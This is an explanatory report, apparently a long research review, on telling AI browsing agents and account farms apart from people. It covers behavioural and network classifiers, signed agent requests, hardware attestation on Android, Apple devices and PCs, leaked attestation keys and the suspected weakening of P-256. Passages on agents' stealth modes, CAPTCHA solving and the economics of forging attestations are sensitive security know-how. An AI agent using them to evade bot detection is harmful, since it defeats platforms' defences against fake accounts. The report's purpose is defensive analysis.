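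The table gives F1 scores for each kind of evidence. The three studies sorted different sets of visitors, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

| Evidence | Wang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | – | 0.54 | – |
| Encrypted connection | – | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Request headers | – | counted with browser traits | 0.79 |
| Browser traits | 0.82 | 0.93 | – |
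| Timing of requests | – | – | 0.85 |
| Behaviour on the page | 0.999 | – | 1.00 |
| All the study's evidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Network evidence works poorly alone because an agent in its owner's browser connects the same way that browser always does. Cloud agents are easier to spot because each company runs them on a few standard machines. One always reported 13 processor cores and a screen size that no other visitor had. In Kang and colleagues' study, three agents had such similar network traffic that the classifier never correctly identified any of them from their connections or headers, but behavioural data distinguished all three.

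Browser traits worked better for Fayolle and colleagues than for Wang and colleagues, probably because the two teams collected different ones. Wang and colleagues used a free library built to recognise devices. Fayolle and colleagues also recorded whether the browser would let a site use features such as notifications and sensors, which depended on how each tool had started its browser.

Fayolle and colleagues compared two agents' visits with stealth mode on and off, and both agents failed reCAPTCHA v3 only when stealth mode was on. One agent's stealth mode introduced unusual headers. The other's sent traffic from data-centre addresses that Google and Cloudflare had already blacklisted, although its normal mode used residential proxies. These are mistakes by particular developers, who could fix them.

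Kang and colleagues also measured how soon a site could identify a visitor. After three requests, the combined F1 score was above 0.6, mostly because of the connection and the headers, and behaviour raised it as the visit went on. A score of 0.6 might justify watching a visitor more closely, but not blocking one.

### How far do these scores carry?

The human samples are the weakest part of all three studies. Fayolle and colleagues used only their own visits, from two Linux laptops. To protect participants' privacy, Kang and colleagues had all 30 use the same laptop, which belonged to the researchers, so the classifier could recognise "people" by that one machine's connection. Wang and colleagues' participants were all undergraduates.

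The samples are also too small to measure false positives at the rates that matter. Wang and colleagues' best classifier made no mistakes, but it faced only about 109 human sessions, a fifth of the 546. When a test of *n* cases produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), which here is 2.8%. Suppose that agents made 5% of sign-ups and the classifier caught every one, but also flagged 2.8% of people:

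honest share of those flagged = (0.95 × 0.028) / (0.95 × 0.028 + 0.05) ≈ 0.35

Even if the classifier gets a perfect test score, about a third of the visitors it flags could be people. Showing that it wrongly flags no more than one person in 2,000 would take about 6,000 human sessions without an error. Those sessions would also have to come from a much wider range of people, including those who use touchscreens, which leave no pointer trail, and password managers, which fill in fields without keystrokes.

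The scores also fell when the task changed. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. With behavioural features alone, F1 dropped from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on which task they held out. Adding browser features kept F1 above 0.93, but this may be only because the agents ran on the same machines in every task and the classifier had learned to recognise those machines.

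None of the three teams tested a detector against an operator who adapts to it. Kang and colleagues argue that imitating people in every layer at once would be expensive, but they left testing this for future work. The argument is weaker for an agent in its owner's browser, because the agent's connection already looks like a person's. Several of the tools changed noticeably during Fayolle and colleagues' four-month study, even though no farm operator was trying to hide them.

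*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how adaptation could affect detection. The Oxford researchers ran agents on 14 language models, gave them search and shopping tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, and tried to identify the model from the agent's actions and their timing. They assumed that the site already knew the visitor was an agent, so their results show how stable behavioural traces are, but not whether those traces distinguish agents from people. The F1 score reached 96% for the most recognisable model, but a classifier trained on agents using one piece of browser-control software did little better than chance on agents using another.

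Disturbing the agents' timing or giving them all the same fixed browsing procedure also weakened the classifier. On one shopping task, the fixed procedure cut F1 from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining on the altered behaviour raised it to 0.96, but the researchers could retrain because they had produced that behaviour themselves and knew which model was behind each visit. A platform has no labelled examples of a farm operator's private set-up until it has caught some of the accounts in another way.

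A website also can't rely on detecting that an agent's set-up is new. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data and measured how well the classifier could flag it as unfamiliar. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.6 for most models, with a best score of 0.84.

Even a perfect detector of AI agents wouldn't be enough to identify abusive accounts, because many agents work for honest people. According to PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot*, Cloudflare has argued that an assistant booking concert tickets doesn't differ meaningfully from a person booking them by hand. The same applies to opening an account. Blocking every agent would stop someone whose assistant signs them up for one shop, but not an account farm that pays workers to open a thousand accounts.

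### Agents that sign their requests

Makers of honest agents often want websites to recognise them. Websites usually identify bots by their request headers or internet addresses, but anyone can put another bot's name in the headers, and cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers. Web Bot Auth replaces these methods with a digital signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September draft, which an Internet Engineering Task Force working group is developing into a standard. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

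The scheme has three steps:

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address it controls.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the secret key to sign a short text containing the name of the website, the time and an expiry time. It sends the signature together with the web address of the published key.
3. The website fetches the published key, or uses a copy it has stored, and checks the signature.

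A valid signature shows that the request came from somebody holding a key that belongs to that address. The website can then allow, limit or block the address, and recognise it next time even if the provider has changed its keys.

The draft trades some security for simplicity. A signature that covers only the website's name is valid for any page there until it expires, so an eavesdropper who copied one could reuse it. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. If somebody steals a key, the provider can take it down, but websites may keep accepting it until their stored copies expire.

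Meunier and Major write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". A valid signature isn't evidence that an agent's purpose is benign, and an operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another. A missing signature isn't evidence of anything either, since most requests are unsigned, whoever sends them. Wang and colleagues name four of their seven agents as examples of agents that don't take part. A farm operator can leave requests unsigned and go through the same checks as everyone else.

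The farm operator could also use a well-known agent that does sign its requests. The signature identifies the service, not the customer, so the farm's sign-ups would carry valid signatures. A platform could limit sign-ups from that service, but that would also limit its honest customers. Amazon's cloud division plans to give each business that uses its AgentCore browser service its own key, according to Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025). A platform could then block one abusive business without affecting the others. It still couldn't count accounts per person, and the draft advises against tying keys to individuals because websites could use them for tracking.

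### Who decides which agents get in?

A website that can verify a signature still has to decide whether to trust the signer, and most site owners have never heard of most agents. Lee's *The age of agents* announced a list of "signed agents" that Cloudflare created in August 2025 to help with this decision. To be listed, an agent must generally act for an end user and not for a single company, its platform must sign its requests, and it must comply with Cloudflare's policy. Developers apply through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard. The first four entries were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the payments company Block's Goose, and two services that rent out remote browsers. Cloudflare's larger customers would be able to set one rule for all signed agents.

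Critics objected at once. The blogger Positiveblue, quoted in Tsai's *Attestation News* (2026), accused Cloudflare of building "an allowlist for the open web" and making developers ask for permission, and added that an application form isn't a standard. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, thinks signing each request is the right technique but objects to letting Cloudflare both judge agents and control their access to websites. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026, so an agent left off its list could have trouble on a large part of the web.

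Cloudflare replied in October 2025 by proposing that anyone could publish such a list as a plain text file of the web addresses where agents publish their keys. Websites could import any number of these lists, just as many already import lists of unwanted internet addresses. Providers could also publish a card with a contact address and the rate of requests to expect. Cloudflare offers its own list in this format and has released demonstration code that reads several lists at once.

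A second company, the vendor Fingerprint, launched its own list in February 2026 with OpenAI, Amazon's AgentCore, Browserbase and Manus, according to SiliconANGLE's *Identity intelligence firm Fingerprint launches AI agent signature ecosystem for the web* (2026). OpenAI and Browserbase were also among Cloudflare's first entries.

The format is open, so companies other than Cloudflare can run a list, contrary to one criticism, and an agent can start signing without anyone's approval. It's still unclear how much power the largest list will have. Most site owners are unlikely to compare lists, and Gundelach and colleagues found that blocking already depends heavily on the hosting company's defaults. A small developer could sign every request correctly, and most sites could still treat its agent as an unknown bot.

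A platform can also block agents it has identified. In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer sees the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, as an early sign of a choice between proprietary platform rules and open protocols. If platforms' own rules prevail, an agent could identify itself with a signature and still be refused access.

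## What does hardware attestation prove?

Hardware attestation produces a signed statement about the visitor's device, whereas the signature on an honest agent's requests identifies the company that runs the agent. A good verdict is strong evidence that a genuine device took part in the sign-up, usually one running its maker's software and an unmodified copy of the platform's app. It isn't evidence that a person was holding the device, that the device has only one account, or that its owner is honest.

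### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose somebody opens an account in a social network's Android app, and the network uses Android key attestation, a feature of the operating system that lets an app prove its keys are in protected hardware. The exchange has five steps:

1. The network's server generates a random number, the challenge, and sends it to the app.
2. The app asks the phone to create a new pair of keys, one secret and one public. The phone does this in its protected hardware, which is either a sealed-off part of the main processor (a trusted execution environment) or a separate security chip.
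3. The protected hardware puts the new public key, the challenge and some facts about the phone into a certificate, and signs it with the phone's attestation key.
4. The app sends the certificate to the server with the rest of its certificate chain. The server checks each signature in turn until it reaches a root certificate that Google has published, and looks up every certificate on Google's list of revoked ones.
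5. The server confirms that the challenge is the one it sent, reads the facts, and decides whether to open the account.

The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* lists the facts that an attestation contains. They include the type of hardware that holds the key, the Android version, the date of the last security update, and whether the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, is locked. They also include the result of the phone's start-up checks, which is one of four: the operating system is the approved one, it is signed by someone else, it has not been verified, or the check failed.

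The certificate lists facts enforced by hardware separately from those enforced by software. Android supplies the name of the app that requested the key, so the server should trust that name only if the start-up facts show an Android version it trusts.

The challenge prevents replay because the signature covers it. A farm operator who has recorded an old answer can't swap in the new challenge without invalidating the signature. If the new challenge is 128 random bits, the chance that any of a million recorded answers contains it is about 3 × 10⁻³³.

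Copying the app to another phone doesn't copy the key, because the app never has it. The app holds only a label for requesting signatures from the hardware, and that label doesn't work on another phone. Google's *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* describes such keys as impossible to export or clone. Apple's equivalent keys are lost even when the same phone is restored from a backup.

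A program can create its own keys and write a certificate in the right format, so a server has to check the root as well as the signatures. According to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, phones launched before Android 7.0 produce a similar certificate in software and sign it with a key that appears in Android's public source code. Anyone could use that key to sign a false statement, and a server that checked only the signatures would accept it.

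The server's list of trusted roots also needs updating. Google introduced a new root in February 2026, and phones that fetch their attestation keys online have used only that root since 10 April. A platform that missed the change would reject genuine phones. Google warns against checking the result on the phone itself, since a compromised phone could fake the check too. Apple gives the same warning in its developer talk *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026).

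All of this assumes that attestation keys stay secret and nobody can forge the signatures. Some keys have leaked. Simons (2026) reports in *First Google and US govt, now GrapheneOS isn’t playing around with security* that Chrome will warn users about certain websites whose certificates depend on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve for digital signatures.

### Google Play Integrity

Most platforms don't want to interpret certificates themselves. Google's Play Integrity service does it for them and returns a verdict. When the app requests the verdict, it includes either a one-time value or a hash of the request it is about to make. The server checks that value or hash when the verdict arrives.

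Google's *Integrity verdicts* divides the result into parts. One shows whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributes, and another shows whether the user got it from there. The device part has three main levels, and a platform receives only the middle one unless it asks for the others.

| Level | Android 13 and later | Android 12 and earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (optional) | A physical Android device with an attestation key that Google provided; the operating system may be modified | The device passes basic system checks |
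| Device (default) | Hardware proof that the bootloader is locked and the operating system is a certified maker's version | A genuine certified device, judged only partly from hardware |
| Strong (optional) | Device level, plus security updates within the last year | Hardware proof of the start-up state, with no recent update needed |

A "strong" verdict can mean less on an old phone than on a new one, so Google advises platforms to check the Android version as well. A separate label identifies the Google-approved emulator that runs Android games on PCs.

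The difference between the columns dates from May 2025, when Google began requiring hardware evidence for all three levels on Android 13 and later. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimated that this would affect about 0.4% of device-level results but cut strong results by about 14.5%. A platform that requires the strong level would turn away many genuine phones that haven't had a recent update.

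The basic level is much less useful against account farms, because Google can't rule out that a phone with only this level is acting as a proxy for a virtual copy of Android running elsewhere. Even the device level doesn't always depend on a fresh hardware signature, because Google can issue a temporary verdict from other signals when hardware signals are unavailable. Google can also change a verdict when it sees excessive activity or signs of a compromised key. The verdict is therefore partly Google's judgement, which a platform can't check the way it can check a certificate chain.

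The platform, not Google's service, decides how to respond to a poor verdict. It could refuse the sign-up or, as Google suggests, ask for further verification.

### Apple's App Attest

App Attest does a similar job for apps on Apple devices. The app first creates a key pair in the Secure Enclave, Apple's protected processor. The platform's server sends a challenge, and the device sends hardware data to Apple, which checks it and returns an attestation with a certificate chain that ends at Apple's own root. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* gives the calculation that ties the certificate to the challenge:

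nonce = SHA-256(authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(challenge))

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and the authenticator data contains facts such as the app's identity. The server repeats the calculation and compares the result with the value in the certificate. If anyone has changed the challenge or the authenticator data, the two values won't match.

The app's identity combines the developer's team identifier with the app's name, so if somebody alters the app and signs it again under a different developer account, the attestation will contain the wrong identity. From iOS 27, the attestation also shows the app's version and whether it came from the App Store, a test release or somewhere else.

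A platform needs only one attestation per key. After that, the app signs individual requests with the key, without contacting Apple. Each signature includes a counter that must increase every time. If it doesn't, a modified copy of the app may be sending requests. A platform could ask for a signature on every post or payment, and so keep checking long after sign-up.

App Attest reached the Mac with macOS 27. Mac owners can switch off the protections that prevent unauthorised code from running or altering system files, so App Attest on a Mac ties each key to a policy that requires these protections. The certificate contains an encoded copy of the policy, which the server must compare with the one value that Apple accepts. If somebody disables the protections to tamper with the app, the server can detect it from the attestation.

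The Mac version of App Attest works only for full apps in a user's session, not for background services, as an Apple engineer explained in the developer forum thread *DCAppAttestService.isSupported always returns false on macOS 27*. It also doesn't give a website a verdict on the browser that opened it. An account farm that signs up through a web page therefore won't face an App Attest check unless the platform requires its own app. Apple has, however, brought a form of attestation to the web through Privacy Pass, as the developers of the Android variant GrapheneOS note in a post that Tsai quotes.

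### TPMs in PCs

Most recent PCs have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a security chip or an equivalent function in the processor. When the PC starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next one before running it. The TPM adds each hash to a register:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

Here *H* is a hash function. Software can extend the register but can't set it to an arbitrary value, so the final value depends on every component and the order in which they ran. When a verifier sends a challenge, the TPM signs it together with the register values. A certificate from the TPM's maker shows that the signing key belongs to a real TPM.

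These signed values are only hashes, so the verifier also needs a list of the ones that correspond to acceptable software. An employer with a thousand identical laptops can keep such a list. A social network would find it far harder, since its users' PCs come from many makers and receive different updates. Browsers also give websites no standard way to request the register values. TPM attestation therefore suits an organisation checking its own computers much better than a platform checking strangers' computers.

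| System | What a good result covers | Who judges the result | Does it rest on hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android key attestation | The key's storage, start-up state, Android version and updates | The platform | Yes, if the chain ends at Google's root and the certificate reports protected hardware |
| Play Integrity | The device level, the app's version and where the user got it | Google, then the platform | Usually for device and strong on Android 13 and later; among older versions, only strong requires it |
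| App Attest | Genuine Apple hardware and the app's identity; on Macs, system protections too | Apple, then the platform | Yes |
| TPM attestation | The software that ran while the PC started | The platform or a service it chooses | Yes, but someone must supply a list of good values |

### A QR code that moves the check to a phone

Many sign-ups happen in a desktop browser, where none of the phone systems can help directly, so Google brings in a phone. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) announced a product on 22 April that is meant to assess people, bots and AI agents. It gives suspicious visitors a QR-code challenge intended "to prove human presence" and make automated fraud too expensive to be worthwhile.

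The web page shows the code, and the visitor scans it with a phone. Google Cloud says the verification then takes place in the phone's trusted execution environment. Android phones already have the necessary software, while iPhones can load a small temporary app. Someone already browsing on a phone gets a button instead. A website's owner can write rules for when to show a challenge, for example when a visitor has a high risk score or comes from a particular network.

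The challenge is still a trial feature. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* list it as a preview from 24 July 2026, and Google's support page calls it experimental. The support page gives these requirements:

| Phone or tablet | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Android | Google Play Services 25.41.30 or later |
| iPhone or iPad, scanning the code | iOS or iPadOS 15.0 or later |
| iPhone or iPad, using the button | Version 16.4 or later, or 15.0 to 16.4 with the reCAPTCHA app installed |

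Google Cloud's own instructions ask for iOS 16 or later, so the two documents disagree about older iPhones.

Visitors who can't use a phone can choose a picture or audio puzzle instead, which for now limits how much protection the QR code can add. An agent that can solve the puzzle doesn't need a phone, and two of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested got past every CAPTCHA they met.

Critics regard the challenge as a form of hardware attestation. Doctorow (2026), who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* that it will let companies block people whose Android phones run without Google's software. Kushnir (2026), in *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged*, compares it with Web Environment Integrity (WEI), a 2023 Google proposal for devices to certify their browsers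 to websites, which Google dropped after objections from Mozilla and others. Kushnir, who sells a competing CAPTCHA, writes that the new challenge uses Play Integrity and requires its device level.

Google documents the Play Services requirement and the use of the trusted execution environment, but its launch post, instructions and support page don't mention Play Integrity, a required level or a signed statement about the phone. Kushnir's inference that a phone must reach a particular Play Integrity level is reasonable, because Play Integrity needs Play Services and Android's attestation relies on the same protected hardware. But Google could also require a recent version of Play Services just because the verification program is part of it. Without a technical description from Google, the inference remains unconfirmed.

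### What a good verdict leaves open

Even when every signature is valid, the account may be in use on a device other than the one attested. Apple acknowledges that a compromised device could pass attestation and then produce valid attestations for modified apps on other devices. The challenge doesn't prevent this, because the response is fresh and signed with a real key.

Attestation also doesn't show that a person is present. The Android Open Source Project notes that a phone can produce an attestation without anybody unlocking the key, even if using the key afterwards requires a fingerprint or passcode. This fits attestation's original purpose, which was to show where a key is stored. An AI agent that operates a genuine phone doesn't change the phone's hardware or start-up state, so those facts are the same whether the agent or the owner is using it.

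Play Integrity can give some indirect evidence of an agent. If a platform asks for it, the verdict shows whether other apps on the phone have permission to view the screen or control the device. Google leaves out accessibility services that have passed its review, so that people who depend on them don't trigger a warning. This signal would show that software could be operating the phone, but not that it was doing so during sign-up. An honest owner might also have such an app for remote help.

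Google is also testing a separate check for a live person. *Google wants you to prove you're human* (McNeal, 2026) describes a reCAPTCHA challenge in which visitors make hand gestures at a webcam and Google analyses the video. People who can't do this get picture and audio puzzles instead.

A platform also needs more than attestation to count the accounts on each phone. Apple recommends creating one key per user in apps that have accounts, so 200 accounts on one iPhone could have 200 keys, all with valid attestations. The platform couldn't tell from the attestations alone that they came from the same phone. On Android, each certificate has the same serial number and owner name, whichever phone produced it.

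Apple and Google therefore offer separate signals that a platform could use to enforce a per-device limit. Apple's gives the approximate number of keys an app has attested on a device in the past 30 days, although reinstalling the app also adds to the count. Google's gives the number of verdicts the app requested on the device in the last hour, which measures activity rather than accounts. Google also has a beta feature, device recall, that lets an app mark a device and read the mark after a reinstall.

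As for honesty, a good verdict helps only to the extent that dishonest users fail the check. Let *p* be the share of sign-ups that are fake, *q* the share of fakes that pass and *h* the share of honest people who pass. Then:

fake share of those who pass = *pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

Suppose that 5% of 1,000,000 sign-ups are fake and 98% of honest sign-ups pass attestation. If half of the fakes come from scripts, which fail, and half from phone farms, which pass, then 25,000 fakes and 931,000 honest sign-ups get through, and the fake share drops from 5% to 2.6%. If all the fakes come from phone farms, the fake share rises to 5.1%, because attestation blocks only honest sign-ups.

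A verdict also describes one device at one moment, but an account can move to another device. When a farm sells an account, the keys stay in the phone that created them, so the buyer's phone has to attest a new key. The platform can see the change, but honest customers also need a new key when they replace their phone or reinstall the app. Apple therefore tells developers not to reject a new key outright.

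## What happens when attestation keys leak or their cryptography weakens?

Anyone who obtains an attestation key can sign statements for phones that don't exist, and platforms may accept them until the issuer revokes the key. Google has responded to leaks by giving new phones their own keys, with certificates that expire within about two months, but many older phones still carry factory keys that they share with other phones. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the algorithm. If it is P-256, as several specialists suspect, a forger might also be able to compute some attestation keys without access to a phone.

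### When a key leaks

A platform trusts the facts in an attestation, such as the start-up state, only because they are signed, so anyone with the key can make up facts and sign them. The random challenge doesn't stop this, because they can sign that too. A per-device limit also fails if each attestation seems to come from a different phone.

The damage from a leaked key depends on how many phones share it. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that phone makers had to install a "batch" key from Google at the factory on every phone with Android 8.0 or later. Sharing the key helps privacy because it identifies a batch rather than one person's phone. But if one copy leaks, a platform can no longer trust attestations from any phone in the batch.

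Google responds by publishing a list of bad keys. It originally put the address of a revocation list inside each certificate, but this proved too inflexible, so in 2019 it switched to a single web address for all certificates. Each entry marks a key as permanently revoked or temporarily suspended, and may give a reason, such as a leak or a software flaw.

Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestations in circulation, checking social media and other public sites, and receiving reports from researchers. It usually revokes a key within several days of finding the leak. It may take longer if it can securely supply the affected phones with new keys, and it considers how many people the revocation would affect. Barnes and Willden had called for immediate revocation in 2019. Google's later caution is understandable, because revoking a batch key makes honest owners' phones fail attestation along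 with the forgeries, but the forgeries keep working while Google waits.

Google's policy gives no total for leaked keys. Anyone can count the entries on the public list, but its format has no field for how many phones shared a key, or how many false statements somebody signed with it. The time for which a leaked key stays useful is easier to describe:

exposure = time to discover the leak + time to revoke the key + time until the platform updates its copy of the list

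Suppose these take 30 days, 5 days and 1 day, and a farm operator opens 1,000 accounts a day. The operator could open 36,000 accounts before the key stopped working. With a limit of three accounts per device, a phone farm would need 12,000 phones to open that many. Revoking the key doesn't close the accounts, so the platform has to find them some other way.

### Giving each phone its own keys

Google's replacement for factory keys is Remote Key Provisioning, which Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes. It works in four steps:

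1. Each phone creates a permanent key pair in its protected hardware. At the factory, the maker reads only the public key and sends it to Google.
2. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, it creates new attestation keys and asks Google to certify them. It signs the request with its permanent key.
3. Google checks the request against the public key from the factory and returns certificate chains for the new keys.
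4. The phone repeats the process when the certificates expire, generally within two months, or when it runs out of keys.

The factory never handles a secret key, so it can't leak one. Google can refuse certificates to phones it knows are running compromised software, and can revoke one phone's key without affecting anyone else's. Each app also receives a different attestation key, which protects the owner's privacy.

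According to Google, leaks affect only the older system. The newer system's remotely provisioned keys could still be extracted if a phone's hardware failed to protect them. Researchers have published physical attacks that recover secret keys from the secure hardware in servers. But someone who extracted a remotely provisioned key would have only one phone's credentials, and Google could stop renewing them.

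The change has been slow. Bires expected Android 13 to make the system mandatory, but it was optional under Android 15, according to Google's later documentation. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this system. Older phones can't replace their factory keys, so leaks will remain a problem for as long as platforms accept those phones.

### The announcements of December 2026

Revocation and remote provisioning both depend on the signatures being secure. With an elliptic curve such as P-256, computing the public key from the secret key is easy, but the reverse should take far too much computation for anyone to attempt. Certificates contain public keys that anyone can read, so if the reverse calculation became feasible, an attacker could work out a secret key from a certificate, however well the phone protected that key.

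On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement reported the same day in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

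The next day NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It too told organisations to move faster. Google then announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting the P-256 keys of certificate authorities, the organisations that sign websites' certificates. Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate chain includes such a key.

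According to the two AI companies' joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had reported them to the government and are withholding their methods. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but they have moved their own migration up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

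### Is P-256 the weak algorithm?

None of these announcements identified a broken algorithm. Google named P-256 but didn't say that anyone had broken it. The most direct report of a break is second-hand. According to *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Schneier didn't know the details, and cautioned that cryptographers call a system broken when it is weaker than it was designed to be, even if nobody can exploit the weakness in practice.

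The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, also infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda notes that the algorithms the agency told operators to look for in their systems include every elliptic curve for ordinary signatures and key exchange except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, isn't among them, and the agency accepts RSA-3072 or P-384 for root keys in the meantime.

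There is an innocent explanation for the list. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, notes that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA-3072, so the same choices would have appeared without any new attack. Martin reports that the cryptographer Adam Back made a similar point, and adds that Google may simply be following the NSA.

Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, changed his mind after Google's announcement, which he thinks supports Valsorda's reading. His count in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026) suggests that Google is giving itself the largest share of the work. About 23% of the web's unexpired certificates depend on a P-256 authority key, and Google's own authority accounts for 15.2 of those percentage points. A company would be unlikely to take that on over the Christmas holidays just to tidy up its certificates.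 P-256 seems likely to be weaker than specialists believed, but the evidence is circumstantial and doesn't show how much weaker.

The danger depends heavily on how much the cryptography weakens. The best public attack on a 256-bit curve needs about √(2²⁵⁶) = 2¹²⁸ steps. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, cites an outside analyst's guess that a new method might need between 2⁶⁴ and 2⁸⁵. A hypothetical machine performing 10¹⁵ steps a second would take about 1,200 years to complete 2⁸⁵ steps and about five hours to complete 2⁶⁴. Petersson stresses that these figures are speculation.

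### Where attestation uses P-256

Chrome's deadline applies to websites' certificates, so it won't affect the chains that phones send to platforms. Those chains use several algorithms.

| System | Algorithms | Can devices already sold change? |
|---|---|---|
| Android with remote provisioning | P-384 root since February 2026, with a post-quantum root planned; elliptic-curve keys below it | Yes, Google regularly supplies new certificates |
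| Android with factory keys | RSA root; the shared key is elliptic-curve or RSA | No |
| Apple's App Attest | P-384 root; P-256 for the keys that apps create | Apps can create new keys, but only of types the hardware and software support |
| TPMs in PCs | P-256 is common; each maker has its own chain | Depends on the maker and model |
| YubiKey 5 security keys | P-256 on all models; P-384 only from firmware 5.6 | No, the firmware is fixed |

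The last row concerns FIDO, a standard for logging in with a secret key held on a phone or a small USB device such as a YubiKey. The algorithms listed are the ones a YubiKey can use for logins. Its maker uses a separate key to vouch for the device.

Neither of Android's roots uses P-256, but a forger who could compute any signing key lower in the chain could sign false statements without attacking the root. The Android Open Source Project lists ECDSA or RSA as the signature method for the older batch keys, depending on the type of key the app requests. ECDSA works with both P-256 and P-384, so the method's name doesn't show whether a batch key is at risk, but a platform could read the curve from the certificates it receives.

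The start-up checks also depend on signatures. If somebody could forge the maker's signature on an operating system, a phone could start altered software and still report it as approved, with a valid signature from the attestation key. Breaking P-256 seems unlikely to make this possible on Pixel phones. The GrapheneOS developers, whom Simons quotes, state that models before the Pixel 11 use P-384 to check the firmware and RSA-4096 to check the operating system. The Pixel 11 adds hardware support for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature method.

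### Why a maker's key is the likelier target

If breaking a P-256 key is possible but takes substantial resources, attackers will choose the most valuable keys. In *Where else does P-256 live?* (2026), Hurst suggests that Chrome started with certificate authorities because one of their keys can be used to vouch for any website. He infers that the attack takes substantial resources, since an easier one would have justified blocking P-256 in every certificate. By the same reasoning, he expects a device maker's boot key to be a valuable target, because it is used to sign for many devices and lasts for years.

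The same comparison applies to account farms, where forging attestations would save the operator the price of the phones. If breaking a key costs *C* and a cheap phone costs *p*, the attack pays only when the key can stand in for more than *C*/*p* phones before anyone revokes it. For example, if breaking a key costs $1 million and a phone costs $50, the operator would need to pass off more than 20,000 imaginary phones as real. A key that belongs to one phone can plausibly represent only that phone, so breaking it would save $50. A shared batch key or a maker's signing key might stand in for 20,000, although so many new phones from one batch could reveal the forgery.

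This calculation assumes that each key takes the same effort to break. Petersson notes that nobody outside the companies and the government knows whether an attacker could reuse work from one key on the next. If an attacker could, individual phones' keys might become worth attacking too, though phone farms don't need forged keys.

### Why phones change more slowly than websites

Hurst attributes the web's speed to three things. Each browser maker decides which authorities it trusts, so it can set a deadline. Most websites' certificates last 90 days and renew automatically, and more than 99% of the affected ones will expire before March. Every browser already accepts P-384 and RSA, so visitors don't need to update first.

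Android phones with remote provisioning come close to this. Google controls the root, and the certificates expire within about two months. The phones' switch to the new root in early 2026 took about ten weeks, and Google could probably replace a weak key higher in the chain similarly. Phones with factory keys meet only one of Hurst's conditions, which is that servers already know how to check RSA and P-384 signatures.

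Security keys are even harder to update. Petersson points out that when researchers found a flaw in the YubiKey's chip in 2024, owners who wanted a hardware fix had to replace the device. Post-quantum support will also need new hardware. A post-quantum signature takes 3,309 bytes in a common version of ML-DSA, compared with 64 for P-256, which is a burden for a small chip. Even a key that supports P-384 can't use it unless the website offers that option.

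The NSA gives the same warning about the keys built into hardware to check its firmware, which buyers may be unable to update later. It advises them to require post-quantum protection when they buy. Platforms that rely on attestation can't follow that advice because they don't choose their users' phones. If attackers could forge signatures from the batch keys on older phones, a platform would have to either keep accepting attestations it could no longer trust or turn away the honest owners of those phones.

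## How much does attestation add to the price of a fake account?

As long as attestation keys stay secret, a farm operator needs real phones to pass attestation, so the added cost per fake account depends on how many accounts share a phone. A $60 phone adds $60 to the cost of an account if it holds only one, but 60 cents per account if it holds 100. Attestation therefore makes fake accounts expensive mainly when the platform can also cap the number of accounts on each phone. No platform seems to have published figures on how much the number or price of its fake accounts changed after it introduced attestation.

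### What does a phone number cost?

Many platforms already require SMS verification, and there is a market of sellers who pass it for a fee. The seller supplies a phone number and forwards the code the platform sends to it. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science* led by Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek at the University of Cambridge, introduced a public index of these fees. The index covers more than 500 platforms in 197 countries and updates daily.

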